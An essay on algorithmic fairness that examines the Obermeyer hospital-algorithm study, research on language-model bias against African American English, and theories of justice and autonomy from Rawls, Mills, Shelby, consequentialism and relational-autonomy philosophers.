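In Mandy's city the injustice is outside the algorithm. It can also get inside, through the target variable, without spoiling the metrics.

Imagine a care programme that serves two groups. Each group has 100 people with one chronic condition, 100 with two, and so on up to five. Doctors and hospitals spend $2,000 a year per condition on people in group A, but only $1,500 on people in group B. The managers want to help the sickest people. They have good data on cost but poor data on illness, so they admit anyone whose predicted cost is at least $6,000. Suppose their predictions are always exactly right.

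| Chronic conditions | Cost in group A | Admitted from A | Cost in group B | Admitted from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | 0 | $1,500 | 0 |
| 2 | $4,000 | 0 | $3,000 | 0 |
| 3 | $6,000 | 100 | $4,500 | 0 |
| 4 | $8,000 | 100 | $6,000 | 100 |
| 5 | $10,000 | 100 | $7,500 | 100 |
| Total | | 300 | | 200 |

The programme turns away the 100 people in group B who have three conditions, although it accepts everyone in group A who is equally ill. Yet the predictor is calibrated, since everyone with a predicted cost of $6,000 does cost $6,000. Its error rates are equal across the groups because it makes no errors. Only the selection rates differ, at 60% and 40%, and the managers could defend that difference because group B does cost less.

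The problem appears in the same formulas when Y stands for illness instead of cost. At a score of $6,000, people in group A have three conditions and people in group B have four, so the score is not calibrated for illness. Each group has 300 people with three or more conditions, and the programme misses none of them in group A but a third in group B.

If the managers predict conditions directly and admit everyone with three or more, they take 300 people from each group and satisfy all three metrics. This benefits the 100 people they used to refuse. But doctors and hospitals still spend $500 less on each condition in group B, or $750,000 a year across the group, and whatever keeps the spending down remains. The 200 people in group B with one or two conditions gain nothing, because they were never candidates for the programme.

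### The hospital algorithm

In 2019, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that the American hospital algorithm, a commercial product, was making almost exactly this mistake. Such tools score about 200 million Americans each year, according to industry estimates. Outside researchers rarely see a commercial algorithm's inputs, outputs and the quantity it predicts, but Obermeyer and colleagues had all three, along with the patients' later health records.

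The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 described themselves as Black and 43,539 as white. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs. The hospital automatically put patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost forward for a programme of extra care, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

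The algorithm predicted patients' costs well but was a poor guide to how ill they were. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients.

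An audit of selection rates alone would have been misleading here. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile of risk scores, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients, which an auditor might have reported as a bias in their favour. But Black patients were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2 for white patients, and should have been selected even more often.

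Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme without the gap in health between Black and white patients with the same risk score. They replaced a white patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated the swap until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Both figures are percentages of the selected patients, which secondary accounts sometimes get wrong. Himmelreich and Lim write that more than 46% of Black patients should have received the extra help and that only 17.7% did. A programme that automatically takes 3% of patients could not have reached that many. On the study's numbers, the proportion of Black patients above the cut-off would still have risen sharply, from about 4.5% to about 12%.

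The simulation used patients' actual health, which nobody knows in advance, so it shows the size of the gap but not the effect of a repair. To test a repair, Obermeyer and colleagues used two-thirds of the data to train three new models that differed only in their target variable, then evaluated them on the remaining third. One target was "avoidable" costs, meaning those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

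| Target variable | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. But the selected patients also accounted for less of the hospital's spending, which matters to a manager who runs the programme to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice to predict cost reasonable, given that one aim of the programme was to reduce costs, and note that the rest of the industry, including non-profit hospitals and government agencies, did the same.

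Doctors had the final say over many enrolments, but their judgement made little difference to the share of Black patients in the programme. That share was 19.2%. It would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random within each band of scores, at the same rates as doctors enrolled them, and 29.2% if the programme had enrolled the patients with the worst predicted health.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own data for almost 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then tried a new target that combined health with cost, which cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. They tested the new target on past data and hoped to use it in a later version of the product.

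Even a perfect version of the algorithm would leave the $1,801 spending gap in place. Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the gap. In a randomised trial that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when they were assigned a Black doctor rather than a white one. Black patients in the study also had fewer specialist visits and planned operations, and more emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that many of them get care late. More places in the programme would help some of these patients, but would do little for those who don't see a doctor at all.

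### Later work on the target

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues worked out what designers should do when they can't measure the outcome they care about and must predict a stand-in. Using a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, they kept cost as the target and compared a model with all 150 available variables, including past costs, age, sex and race, to one with only the 128 that described current health. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model selected more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients.

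Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that extra information, which normally improves a prediction, can worsen it when the model predicts a stand-in for the real outcome, such as arrests instead of offences. Roughly, a variable worsens the prediction if, among people who are otherwise alike, it rises with the stand-in but falls with the real outcome. In their example, two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed district. If the district has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because the police there catch a larger share. A model that predicts arrests will still give that person the higher risk score.

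Leaving out race isn't always the right choice. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) reports that, in a different set of clinical data, a model without race underestimated the risk to Black participants. Adding race raised their share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. One likely reason for the underestimate is that their family medical histories were less complete, so the distortion was in an input rather than in the target. Whether to include race therefore depends on how the data were produced. Software can help choose among possible targets once someone has proposed them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could pick out the least biased target in the hospital data from a sample of 1,024 patients.

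### Dialect and language models

The hospital algorithm had one target variable, which its designers could replace, but nobody chooses how a language model measures a quality such as professionalism. The model learns from vast amounts of text and can pick up the judgements of a whole society, including the low opinion that many American employers, teachers and landlords have of African American English. This dialect has its own consistent grammar, and people who dislike it can put its speakers at a disadvantage without mentioning race.

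In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested for bias based on dialect with a method from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear speakers of two dialects and describe each speaker. They gave twelve models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English and in standard American English, and compared what the models predicted about the writers. In the stricter version, each pair of texts had the same meaning but differed in details such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy".

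The adjectives that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated most strongly with African Americans were all positive when the prompts named the group, but all negative when only the use of African American English hinted at race. Across the models, the hidden stereotypes were closest to those psychologists recorded among Americans in 1933. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs and, in an imaginary murder trial, chose the death penalty more often for defendants who spoke it. A general bias against non-standard writing can't explain these results, because Appalachian English and texts full of random errors did not produce the same pattern. Training on human feedback, which developers use partly to stop models from making offensive statements, widened the gap between the open and hidden stereotypes.

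The result has held up on much newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested nineteen models from nine organisations early in 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One experiment changed only the name in a short biography, and all nineteen models rated people with Black or Arab names as slightly more hireable than people with white names. The other changed only the dialect, and all nineteen rated the writer as less hireable in African American English. The share of "yes" answers fell by an average of 31 percentage points for hireability, 69 for whether the writer was educated and 77 for whether the tone was professional.

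Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected, and perhaps overcorrected, the bias that is easiest to check. An employer who swaps "Emily" for "Lakisha" and compares the scores would conclude that the model was fair, or even that it favored Black applicants. The test would correctly measure the effect of the name but miss the much larger penalty for dialect.

Accuracy is no better a defence of these models than it was of the hospital algorithm, which was accurate about a quantity that injustice had already distorted. Many employers do think that the dialect sounds unprofessional, and a model that predicts their opinion will reproduce it. The defence is even harder to apply to anger and toxicity, which almost all the models also found more often in the dialect versions.

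The size of Törnberg's gaps is less certain than their direction, because the dialect experiment used only 35 pairs of texts, written to include known features of the dialect. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 real tweets, each with a translation into standard English, but tested fewer and older models. The models rated the texts from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The bias was stronger when a model saw both versions together than when it rated each alone, which is worrying because recruiters who use a model to rank candidates are asking it to compare them. Naming the dialect in the prompt made the bias worse, contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues had found when they mentioned race openly. When Kondapally and colleagues retrained a model to give both versions the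 same score, the gap shrank for some traits, but not consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

Models also differ in how they handle African American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that, for all six models, standard English was the more predictable continuation of a text written in the dialect. On a multiple-choice version of the task, Phi-4 picked the standard continuation 59.9% of the time, but Gemma-3 picked the dialect more often and DeepSeek-R1 picked the two almost equally, so the bias is not inevitable, at least on this task.

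People who write in African American English may also get worse answers. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave models from four families, including GPT-5.5, the same problems in mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning in both dialects. Models of every family and size reasoned worse on the African American English versions. This is a gap in performance rather than a sign of prejudice, and comparing error rates would reveal it.

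Yang then tested whether the accuracy gap came from the way models split text into short pieces called tokens, because they split the dialect into slightly more of them. When Yang made nine models read the problems one character at a time instead, the gap widened in five and narrowed in four. During training, the two versions of one problem also pushed a model's parameters in directions that differed more than those from two unrelated documents in standard English. Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every stage, so developers can't correct it by changing a single setting. Even if they removed it completely, a human interviewer could still hold the dialect against a job applicant.

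### Metrics as diagnosis

Defenders of fairness metrics can accept nearly all of this. A researcher can set a condition on error rates without believing it is a complete theory of justice, and it is unfair to blame a formula for leaving rents or clinics unchanged. Ferrara treats metrics as diagnostic tools and acknowledges their defects. When groups are small, chance alone can produce a gap, and a model that treats a group worse on one feature and better on another may look fair overall.

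The hospital study is the best evidence for this reply. Obermeyer and colleagues found the racial gap with an ordinary calibration test that used health instead of cost. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer called on manufacturers to run "a basic set of audits" before a product reaches patients. Such audits are cheap and would catch a good deal. But they would have missed this bias if the auditors had checked the predictions against cost, and the formula gives an auditor no reason to prefer health. An auditor would have to suspect the gap in spending already to know to use health.

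The reply also does not justify a company, like the one in Mandy's city, presenting a passed test as social justice. But it does counter the claim that metrics are only cosmetic. After the hospital study appeared, New York's regulators told Optum, the company responsible for the algorithm, to stop using it or produce evidence against the findings, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The study gave regulators a specific fault to raise with the company, which a general complaint about racism in American medicine would not have done.

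## Can mainstream moral theory be extended to social structures?

An auditor who checks the hospital algorithm against health instead of cost must already believe that sick people have a claim to care regardless of past spending on them, and that belief comes from moral theory. Rawls's theory of justice and consequentialism, which AI ethicists already use, seem able to supply more beliefs of this kind. Rawls wrote about institutions from the start, and consequentialists can count every effect of an action, however distant. Critics reply that Rawls left out the power behind racism and sexism, and that adding up harms hides injustices with no single victim.

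### Rawls's principles and AI

Rawls places the people who choose society's rules behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about how people and economies work, but not their own class, race, sex, talents or idea of a good life. They have no reason to accept a rule that favours white people, because any of them may turn out to be Black. In full, the two principles they would choose are:

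1. Everyone has the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, political rights and the protection of the law.
2. Social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if (a) they attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and (b) they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

Fair equality of opportunity requires that people with the same ability and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects, wherever in society they start, so a ban on discrimination is not enough. Part (b) is the difference principle. Suppose a society can choose among three economic systems. In the first, everyone earns $20,000 a year. In the second, the poorest group earns $25,000 and the richest $90,000. In the third, the poorest group earns $23,000 and the richest $150,000. The difference principle selects the second, because the poorest do best there.

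These principles apply to the "basic structure", which includes the constitution, property law, the economy and the family. One of Rawls's reasons for applying them there is close to Young's account of Sandy. Bargains that are each fair can, over the years, leave some people so poor that they must take whatever the rich offer, so institutions have to keep correcting the results. Rawls even accepts that a social system can be unjust when none of its institutions is unjust by itself, in a passage quoted in *Rawls and racial justice* (Matthew, 2017).

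Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* mentions technology only three times, by the count of DeepMind researcher Gabriel (2022) in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*. Gabriel argues that courts, welfare offices and banks now work through both people and software, so Rawls's principles apply to AI wherever such institutions use it. AI systems there can correct or worsen the inequalities that build up from individual choices, and they have a "profound and pervasive" effect on people's lives. A credit score can help cause the default it predicts, because lenders charge more to borrowers they label a risk, and the higher price makes default more likely.

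Gabriel draws several demands from this. Institutions must be able to justify an AI system to people with different moral beliefs, so a company's private goals are not a sufficient reason to use it. Developers must also test the system and explain its performance in plain language. Privacy may now belong on the list of basic liberties. Fair equality of opportunity may require a system to counteract disadvantages that long predate it. Under the difference principle, a system has to make the worst-off people as well off as any alternative design could, which is much stricter than the "net benefit" in the Australian framework. The makers of the hospital algorithm would have had to compare cost with other targets and defend their choice by its effect on the worst-off patients. Gabriel doesn't think a government can allow any design and compensate the losers through taxes afterwards, partly because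 money can't restore the self-respect that a system may have taken away.

The demands are not fully definite. Gabriel admits that someone still has to turn them into guidelines, and that treating individuals consistently may conflict with giving groups similar outcomes. Gabriel is also unsure how far the demands apply beyond major institutions, for example to search engines, though even there developers have a duty not to undermine just institutions.

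Computer scientists have often gone further than Gabriel and put one of Rawls's principles directly into a model. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) objects that principles for the basic structure of society are not meant to govern individual actions. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) considers a consumer text-messaging app whose designers would have to apply Rawls's theory, and doubts that anyone could apply all of it there. Rawls also ranked liberty and fair opportunity above the difference principle. A programmer who uses only the difference principle has changed the theory, so if this version fails, that is poor evidence against Rawls.

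### Silva's objection

Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, argues that the theory itself is unsuited to addressing racist or sexist AI. The "worst off" in the difference principle are the people with the least income or wealth, not a race or a sex, although several writers on AI have assumed otherwise. In an invented example, half of a country's poorest group is Black and half is white, and the government must choose between two job-matching systems. One raises the white members' incomes by $3,000 and the Black members' by $1,000. The other raises everyone's by $1,500. The difference principle favours the first because it raises the group's average income more, even though it widens the racial gap.

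Rawls's ranking of his principles partly resolves this. If equally able and motivated Black job-seekers have worse prospects under the first system, that system violates fair equality of opportunity, and the government must reject it before applying the difference principle.

Silva's other argument is harder to answer. Following the philosopher A. John Simmons, Silva reads Rawls's advice for unjust societies as advice on how to reach a fully just one. On this reading, a reform is right only if it helps to reach that goal and is morally permissible, politically feasible and likely to succeed. Leaving some racism in place could then be acceptable if it were a necessary stage on the way to full justice. It is unclear how often this would happen, because Rawls says little about what the conditions mean.

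Silva adapts a real classroom exercise to show what Rawls's theory leaves out. After the assassination of Martin Luther King, Jane Elliott, a schoolteacher in Iowa, told her class that blue-eyed children were cleaner and smarter than brown-eyed ones, and barred the brown-eyed children from the playground equipment. In Silva's version, Elliott also seats them in a back corner. Weeks later, she no longer notices when Suzy, a very bright brown-eyed girl, raises her hand, because she has lost the habit of looking that way. If we treat the classroom as a society, Rawls would call it unjust, but only because it violates his two principles. Silva wants a theory that also identifies the power at work.

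Suzy's case is better evidence for Silva than the playground ban, which any liberal would reject at once. No rule requires the teacher to ignore Suzy. The result violates fair equality of opportunity, because she has worse prospects than a blue-eyed child of equal ability, but that principle gives nobody a reason to check whether the cause is where the teacher looks. To find such causes, Silva recommends Young, who valued meetings where people compare their experiences. In such meetings, women came to recognise that what their colleagues had called flirting was sexual harassment. People turned down by a parole algorithm might likewise discover a pattern in what each had taken for bad luck. These meetings are a good way to find injustice, but a follower of Rawls can also use them to learn where opportunity is unequal.

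### Mills and Shelby

The American philosopher Charles Mills spent much of his career on racial justice, which Rawls had neglected. In *Theorizing Racial Justice*, Mills (2024) asks why Western political philosophers have written so little about it, when the demand for it is far older than Black Lives Matter. His main opponent was Tommie Shelby, who thinks Rawls's theory has the resources to address racial justice, even though Rawls made little use of them.

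One complaint was that Rawls's theory hides racism because people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own race. Shelby (2004), in *Race and Social Justice*, replies that Rawls withholds this knowledge because racial inequality is unjustified and nobody should be able to bargain for their own group. Rawls also counted the wrongness of racial discrimination among the firm convictions that any acceptable theory has to fit. The ignorance is temporary, because when people write a constitution and pass laws in later stages of Rawls's procedure, they know the general facts of their society, including whether racism has held some groups back.

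According to Matthew, Mills agreed that Rawls's principles and suitable laws against discrimination would keep racial injustice out of a society with no history of injustice. He objected that no such society exists. He distinguished what justice requires where nothing has gone wrong from what it requires to repair past wrongs. He thought that knowing the first does not help with the second, because it describes a goal on "an alternate timeline to which we have no access".

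Shelby's answer was Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. To achieve it in America, he argued, the government would have to redistribute a great deal of wealth, expand education and employment, and act aggressively against discrimination in jobs, housing and lending. This would remove many of the disadvantages that past racism left behind. Mills replied that Rawls never used the principle in this way, even in passages where it would have been natural, and that Shelby had confused the wrong of losing out in the ordinary working of a market with the wrong of losing out because of racial oppression.

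Matthew accepts that the wrongs differ but denies that this defeats Shelby's view, using an example from the philosopher Miriam Ronzoni. Families in some society pressure girls not to apply to competitive schools. The schools give girls preference and extra support, but few apply. If fair opportunity meant only that existing institutions should do their best, this society would be just. Ronzoni thinks it is unjust as long as different institutions could do better, because the principle of fair opportunity describes a result. So where racism has left one group with little wealth and worse prospects, a government can't achieve fair opportunity without undoing that disadvantage, whatever its source.

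This seems right, and it means that much of the gap Mills found lies in how philosophers applied the principles. In the hospital case, fair opportunity gives a reason to object both to the lower spending on Black patients and to the algorithm that copied it, if poorer care damages their prospects. But two problems remain in the principles themselves. Victims of past injustice may also deserve an apology or full compensation, which equal prospects don't provide. The basic liberties also protect private choices about where to live and whom to befriend, and Matthew argues that racial injustice can arise from these choices even under just institutions. Something similar happened in Sandy's city, where families moved to the suburbs and money followed them. A government that follows Rawls can't forbid such moves, though it can fund the inner-city schools properly.

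### Weighing harms and benefits

Consequentialism has no special rules for institutions, so it applies to private choices as easily as to laws. Himmelreich and Lim make three objections to a common version, in which an assessor asks whether an AI system would leave people worse off than they would be without it, and whether its benefits outweigh its harms.

The assessor usually looks for harm to individuals and may miss harm to a group. Advertisers who present Black neighbourhoods of New York as edgy and exotic may harm no particular resident, and a Black owner who lets his apartment to tourists may even gain. The advertisements can still strengthen stereotypes about Black Americans. Some values also don't concern harm. An employer might secretly track what its staff eat and how they exercise, and use the data to serve them healthier lunches. The staff benefit, but most people would still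 find the secret tracking wrong. An assessor also has to decide how to add up harms and benefits across people, as in the case of Jones and the football match, and people in a free society disagree deeply about how to do this.

Consequentialists have a good answer to the first objection, because their theory doesn't require them to assess one decision at a time. Suppose a woman applies for 20 jobs and each time has a 10% chance of an offer, independent of the others. Her chance of getting no offer is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If every employer uses screening software that cuts her chance of an offer to 8%, her chance of getting none rises to 0.92²⁰, or about 19%. Someone who assesses one employer's software finds a loss of two percentage points, but across all 20 applications she is more than one and a half times as likely to get no offer. If the employers all use the same software, their decisions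 won't be independent, and the same people may be rejected everywhere. Consequentialists can also count the jobs and apartments people lose because of stereotypes, even if nobody can trace which ones.

The consequentialist can also reply that a system should be compared with the best available alternative, rather than with a world where it doesn't exist. The hospital's programme may have harmed nobody compared with having no extra care at all, but a model that predicted illness would have reached more of the sickest patients. Himmelreich and Lim concede in a footnote that some guides which start from harms, such as one by Microsoft, avoid part of the problem.

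Jobs are a harder case for consequentialists, because when one applicant loses a job, another usually gets it, so the total benefit may stay the same. Consequentialists can reply that a job is worth more to someone who has been out of work for a year. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to people who are badly off, can go further and add up, for example, the square roots of people's welfare. If a policy takes 11 units from someone who has 36 and gives 16 to someone who has 100, total welfare rises by 5, but the sum of the square roots falls from 16 to about 15.8, so the prioritarian rejects the policy. The prioritarian would reject it for the same reason whether racism or a flood made the first person poor. Anyone who thinks that a society owes more to the victims of its own injustice therefore needs a further principle.

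In the case of the secret lunches, a consequentialist may say that such surveillance gives employers dangerous power over their staff, and that people who discover it will stop trusting those employers. If nobody discovers it and the power does no damage, the consequentialist must either accept the surveillance or count privacy as good in itself. Consequentialists can value things other than welfare, but counting privacy adds one more value for people to disagree about. Still, disagreement is a weak reason to prefer justice to consequentialism. Himmelreich and Lim hope that theories of justice can regulate a society whose members disagree about morality, but Mills and Shelby disagree just as deeply about what justice requires.

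Counting indirect effects also requires knowledge that consequentialism doesn't provide. Before an assessor can include the other 19 employers, someone has to find out that they use the same software and that the rejections add up. Young's kind of explanation provides these facts, so the two approaches work better together than alone.

### Do we need a picture of the just society?

Mills criticised ideal theory as a habit of mind that extends beyond Rawls, and Fazelpour and Lipton find the same habit in research on fair algorithms. A researcher imagines a fair world, for instance one in which race makes no difference to who gets a loan. She then writes a metric for the distance between a model's decisions and that world, and adjusts the model to reduce that distance.

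Measuring only how far groups are from equality misses some wrongs. A judge who refuses parole to every prisoner without reading the files satisfies any demand for equal treatment between groups. This kind of metric also treats different gaps alike. In American universities, admission rates differ between white and East Asian students, and between white and Black students. The first gap appears to favour East Asian students in spite of past discrimination against them, while the second is a result of discrimination. The metric gives a university no reason to respond to the two gaps differently.

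Shortening the distance can even do harm. Lipton and other colleagues studied methods that forbid a model to use an applicant's sex but require it to admit men and women at equal rates. On data from a graduate programme in computer science, such a model favoured applicants who resembled women on paper, such as those who wanted to study human-computer interaction, a field many women already chose, over those who wanted to study machine learning. This put women who applied in the most male-dominated fields at a disadvantage, although women were most needed there.

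Fazelpour and Lipton also reinterpret the proofs that no model can satisfy several fairness metrics at once, as in the COMPAS dispute. They take the proofs to show that someone who controls only a model's predictions can't remove every inequality that an unjust society has produced. This is a more modest conclusion than the one some people draw, that fairness is impossible.

Estrada (2020), in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, gives two reasons why the habit is so common. The first is that AI ethicists come from many disciplines. A philosopher and an engineer can easily agree that fairness is good and start modelling it, but it is much harder for them to agree on what fairness requires of a particular police force. The second is that technology companies pay for much of the research, and abstract work threatens them less than questions about labour or profit. This explanation is plausible but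 rests mainly on Estrada's own observation of the field. Estrada also notes that several of the field's best-known books are about the effects of technology on real people, so the habit is far from universal.

Defenders of ideal theory reply that nobody can call a society unjust without some standard of justice. The economist Amartya Sen thinks this is exaggerated, since we don't need a theory of the perfect society to condemn slavery or famine. Matthew agrees about the obvious cases but thinks the less obvious ones do need a theory. For example, a group with worse schools has a strong complaint if equal opportunity means equal prospects for equal talent, but no complaint against anyone if it means only that employers choose the best-qualified applicant. Ideals also limit what reformers may do. It would be wrong to publicly execute people who discriminate, even if it were very effective.

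The reply succeeds against anyone who wants to do without ideals, but Fazelpour and Lipton keep them. They follow Elizabeth Anderson in treating an ideal as a hypothesis about how to solve a problem, which people should revise if it fails in practice. For example, a race-blind society may be a good ideal, but if race-blind admissions leave Black students further behind, that is evidence against the policy and perhaps against the ideal. People still need a standard to judge that falling behind is a failure, but it can be much less than a complete plan for a just society.

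### Two principles for judging algorithms

Companies and courts cannot wait for a just society, so some philosophers have looked for principles they could apply now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* leaves open whether people who use data owe others only accuracy or must also consider how accurate data can prolong unfairness. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman takes the second view. Her principle is that if an action would compound a prior injustice, that is a reason against it. Someone compounds an injustice by acting on its effects in a way that makes them worse or carries them into another part of the victim's life. In her example, an insurer charges more to women whose partners have beaten them, because its figures, which may be correct, show that such women are more likely to be hurt again.

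Hellman's principle fits the hospital algorithm well, because the programme used the low spending on Black patients as a reason to refuse them extra care. Unlike a fairness metric, the principle makes the origin of the data matter, and it applies to the person making the decision even if someone else committed the original wrong.

The principle against compounding injustice can't separate injustice from bad luck. If a landlord turns Sandy away because she has no savings, he compounds an injustice only if her lack of savings was unjust, and Young and her critics disagree about that. The principle also provides a reason without establishing how strong it is, so it doesn't settle what the insurer should do if equal prices would drive it out of business. It doesn't always favour one decision over another, either. A bank may compound an injustice by refusing Mandy a loan because she is poor, or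 by lending her more than she can repay. Some philosophers would distinguish more finely between kinds of evidence, and *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes a test of "counterfactual independence", which depends on whether the evidence would keep its value without the injustice.

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), Seth Lazar and Jake Stone judge the prediction itself, before anyone acts on it. They take a position between two camps. Maximalists want people to build just societies and forget about abstract criteria for algorithms, while minimalists want engineers to care only about performance and leave the social costs to policy-makers. Lazar and Stone argue that "differential model performance for systematically disadvantaged groups" can be grounds for moral criticism of a model, independently of its later effects. A language model that reasons worse in African American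 English is therefore open to criticism even if no user has yet suffered from it. On this view, engineers also have a duty to address such differences, because they can do something about performance.

The principle protects groups that are already disadvantaged, so it avoids the symmetry that Fazelpour and Lipton criticise. A model that performs slightly worse for rich men is not unjust in the same way. But an engineer needs a theory of society to know which groups are disadvantaged. The word "can" also leaves open how large a gap must be to be unjust, and whether a gap caused by a shortage of data is as bad as one caused by prejudice.

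The principle also provides no way to distinguish a good target variable from a bad one. The model in the invented care programme predicted costs equally well for both groups, so the principle would give no grounds for criticising it unless an engineer had some other reason to measure performance by illness. Lazar and Stone separate the justice of a prediction from the justice of the decisions people make with it. A police force could therefore use a model that is equally accurate for poor and rich districts to search the poor ones far more harshly, and that injustice would fall outside predictive justice.

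## Does respect for autonomy protect people with little power to choose?

The principle of autonomy concerns what people can decide rather than what they receive, which is the focus of fairness metrics and the difference principle, so it seems to better protect people with little power. The moral philosopher Simona Tiribelli, in *Inequalities and artificial intelligence* (2023), thinks autonomy matters even more than fairness for reducing inequality, because people with a fair share of opportunities may still lack the power to use them. But she argues that AI ethicists understand autonomy too narrowly for the principle to reduce inequality in this way.

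### Consent, control and oversight

In most AI guidelines, respect for autonomy means consent to the use of one's data, control over what a system does with it, and oversight by a human who can overrule the system. Tiribelli bases this description on terms that Jobin and colleagues recorded in their survey, such as "informational self-determination" and the freedom to withdraw consent. They also recorded freedom from exploitation, manipulation and surveillance, so some guidelines go further than she suggests. But exploitation is harder to audit than consent, because an auditor can confirm in minutes that a consent form exists but has to argue that a practice is exploitative.

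In an invented case, Nadia sells vegetables at a market and needs $200 to replace her broken refrigerator. The bank doesn't make such small loans. The only lender that does works through a phone app, which requires access to her location, messages and 300 contacts, whom the lender may text if she falls behind. A clear notice explains all this. Nadia reads it, dislikes the terms and agrees, because without a refrigerator her stock will rot. She may withdraw her consent at any time, but must then repay the whole loan at once. If the software turns someone down, an employee reviews the decision.

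The designer has provided a plain notice, a way to withdraw and a human reviewer, which is everything the narrow reading of autonomy requires. Nobody has deceived or threatened Nadia. Yet the lender now knows a great deal about her and can embarrass her in front of everyone she knows, which makes it harder for her to refuse its next demand. Consent protects people by letting them say no, but Nadia is not in a position to refuse. A welfare office that made benefits depend on the same permissions would put claimants in the same position.

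### The argument against rational choice

In *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023) blame the principle's shortcomings on the theory of autonomy behind it. They argue that AI ethics has adopted a single, mainly liberal idea of autonomy as rational self-determination. Under this idea, people govern themselves when they weigh their options, choose for their own reasons and still endorse those reasons on reflection.

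In her other paper, Tiribelli argues that oppression can shape both the options people have and how they reflect on them. Nadia has only one lender to choose from because banks don't serve people like her. Oppression may also have shaped her values. If officials have questioned her about her private life since childhood, she may believe that privacy is for the rich, and that belief will affect how she decides whether to agree. Her choice is then partly a rationalisation of her position. A system can respect every such choice and still widen the gap in power between borrower and lender. Mhlambi and Tiribelli add that the liberal principle misses harms tied to the legacy of colonisation, which fall most heavily on people who are already marginalised.

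The point about options is more secure than the point about preferences, because anyone can check whether a second lender exists, but it is very hard to show that oppression produced a particular person's wishes. Tiribelli also cites research on bounded rationality, which finds that most people don't choose as the rational model describes. This is also true of rich investors, so the finding is a reason to protect everyone from badly designed choices but adds little to the case about oppression.

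### Relational autonomy

Feminist philosophers have developed an alternative called relational autonomy, which holds that a person's capacity for self-government depends on social relations and conditions. People learn to deliberate from others, and they need others to take their decisions seriously. Beyond this, relational theorists disagree about what makes a choice autonomous.

On some accounts, whether a choice is autonomous depends only on how it came about. John Christman, for example, asks whether a person would disown a desire if she reflected on how she acquired it. Nadia passes this test easily, since nothing about how she came to want a refrigerator would make her reject that desire. A designer who accepted this account would have to avoid countdown clocks and other tricks, explain why the lender wants the contact list, and give Nadia time to talk the loan over with someone. These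 changes would be improvements, but they would leave the terms of the loan the same.

Natalie Stoljar holds that the content of a person's reasons also matters, and that a preference can't be autonomous if it rests on an oppressive norm. Nadia's choice meets this condition if she agrees because she needs the money, even though she thinks the lender is wronging her, but not if she agrees because she believes that poor people have no claim to privacy. The designer can't tell which reason she has, since she would press the same button either way, but can at least avoid messages that encourage this belief, such as "honest borrowers have nothing to hide".

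Marina Oshana judges autonomy by a person's situation instead of her state of mind. She holds that people are autonomous only if they have real control over their lives, which requires a range of acceptable options and enough security that others can't dictate to them. By this standard, Nadia isn't autonomous, whatever she believes. The designer would have to offer the loan without the contact list and let her withdraw consent without repaying everything at once. But no designer can open a second lender in her town, so banks and governments would have to provide part of what Oshana's account requires.

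Catriona Mackenzie combines three separate tests of autonomy: the freedoms and opportunities a person has, her skill in governing herself, and her sense that she is entitled to decide. Nadia may govern herself well and feel entitled to decide, yet have few opportunities. Mackenzie's account seems the most useful for judging AI systems, because it identifies a serious fault in Nadia's situation without implying that anything is wrong with Nadia.

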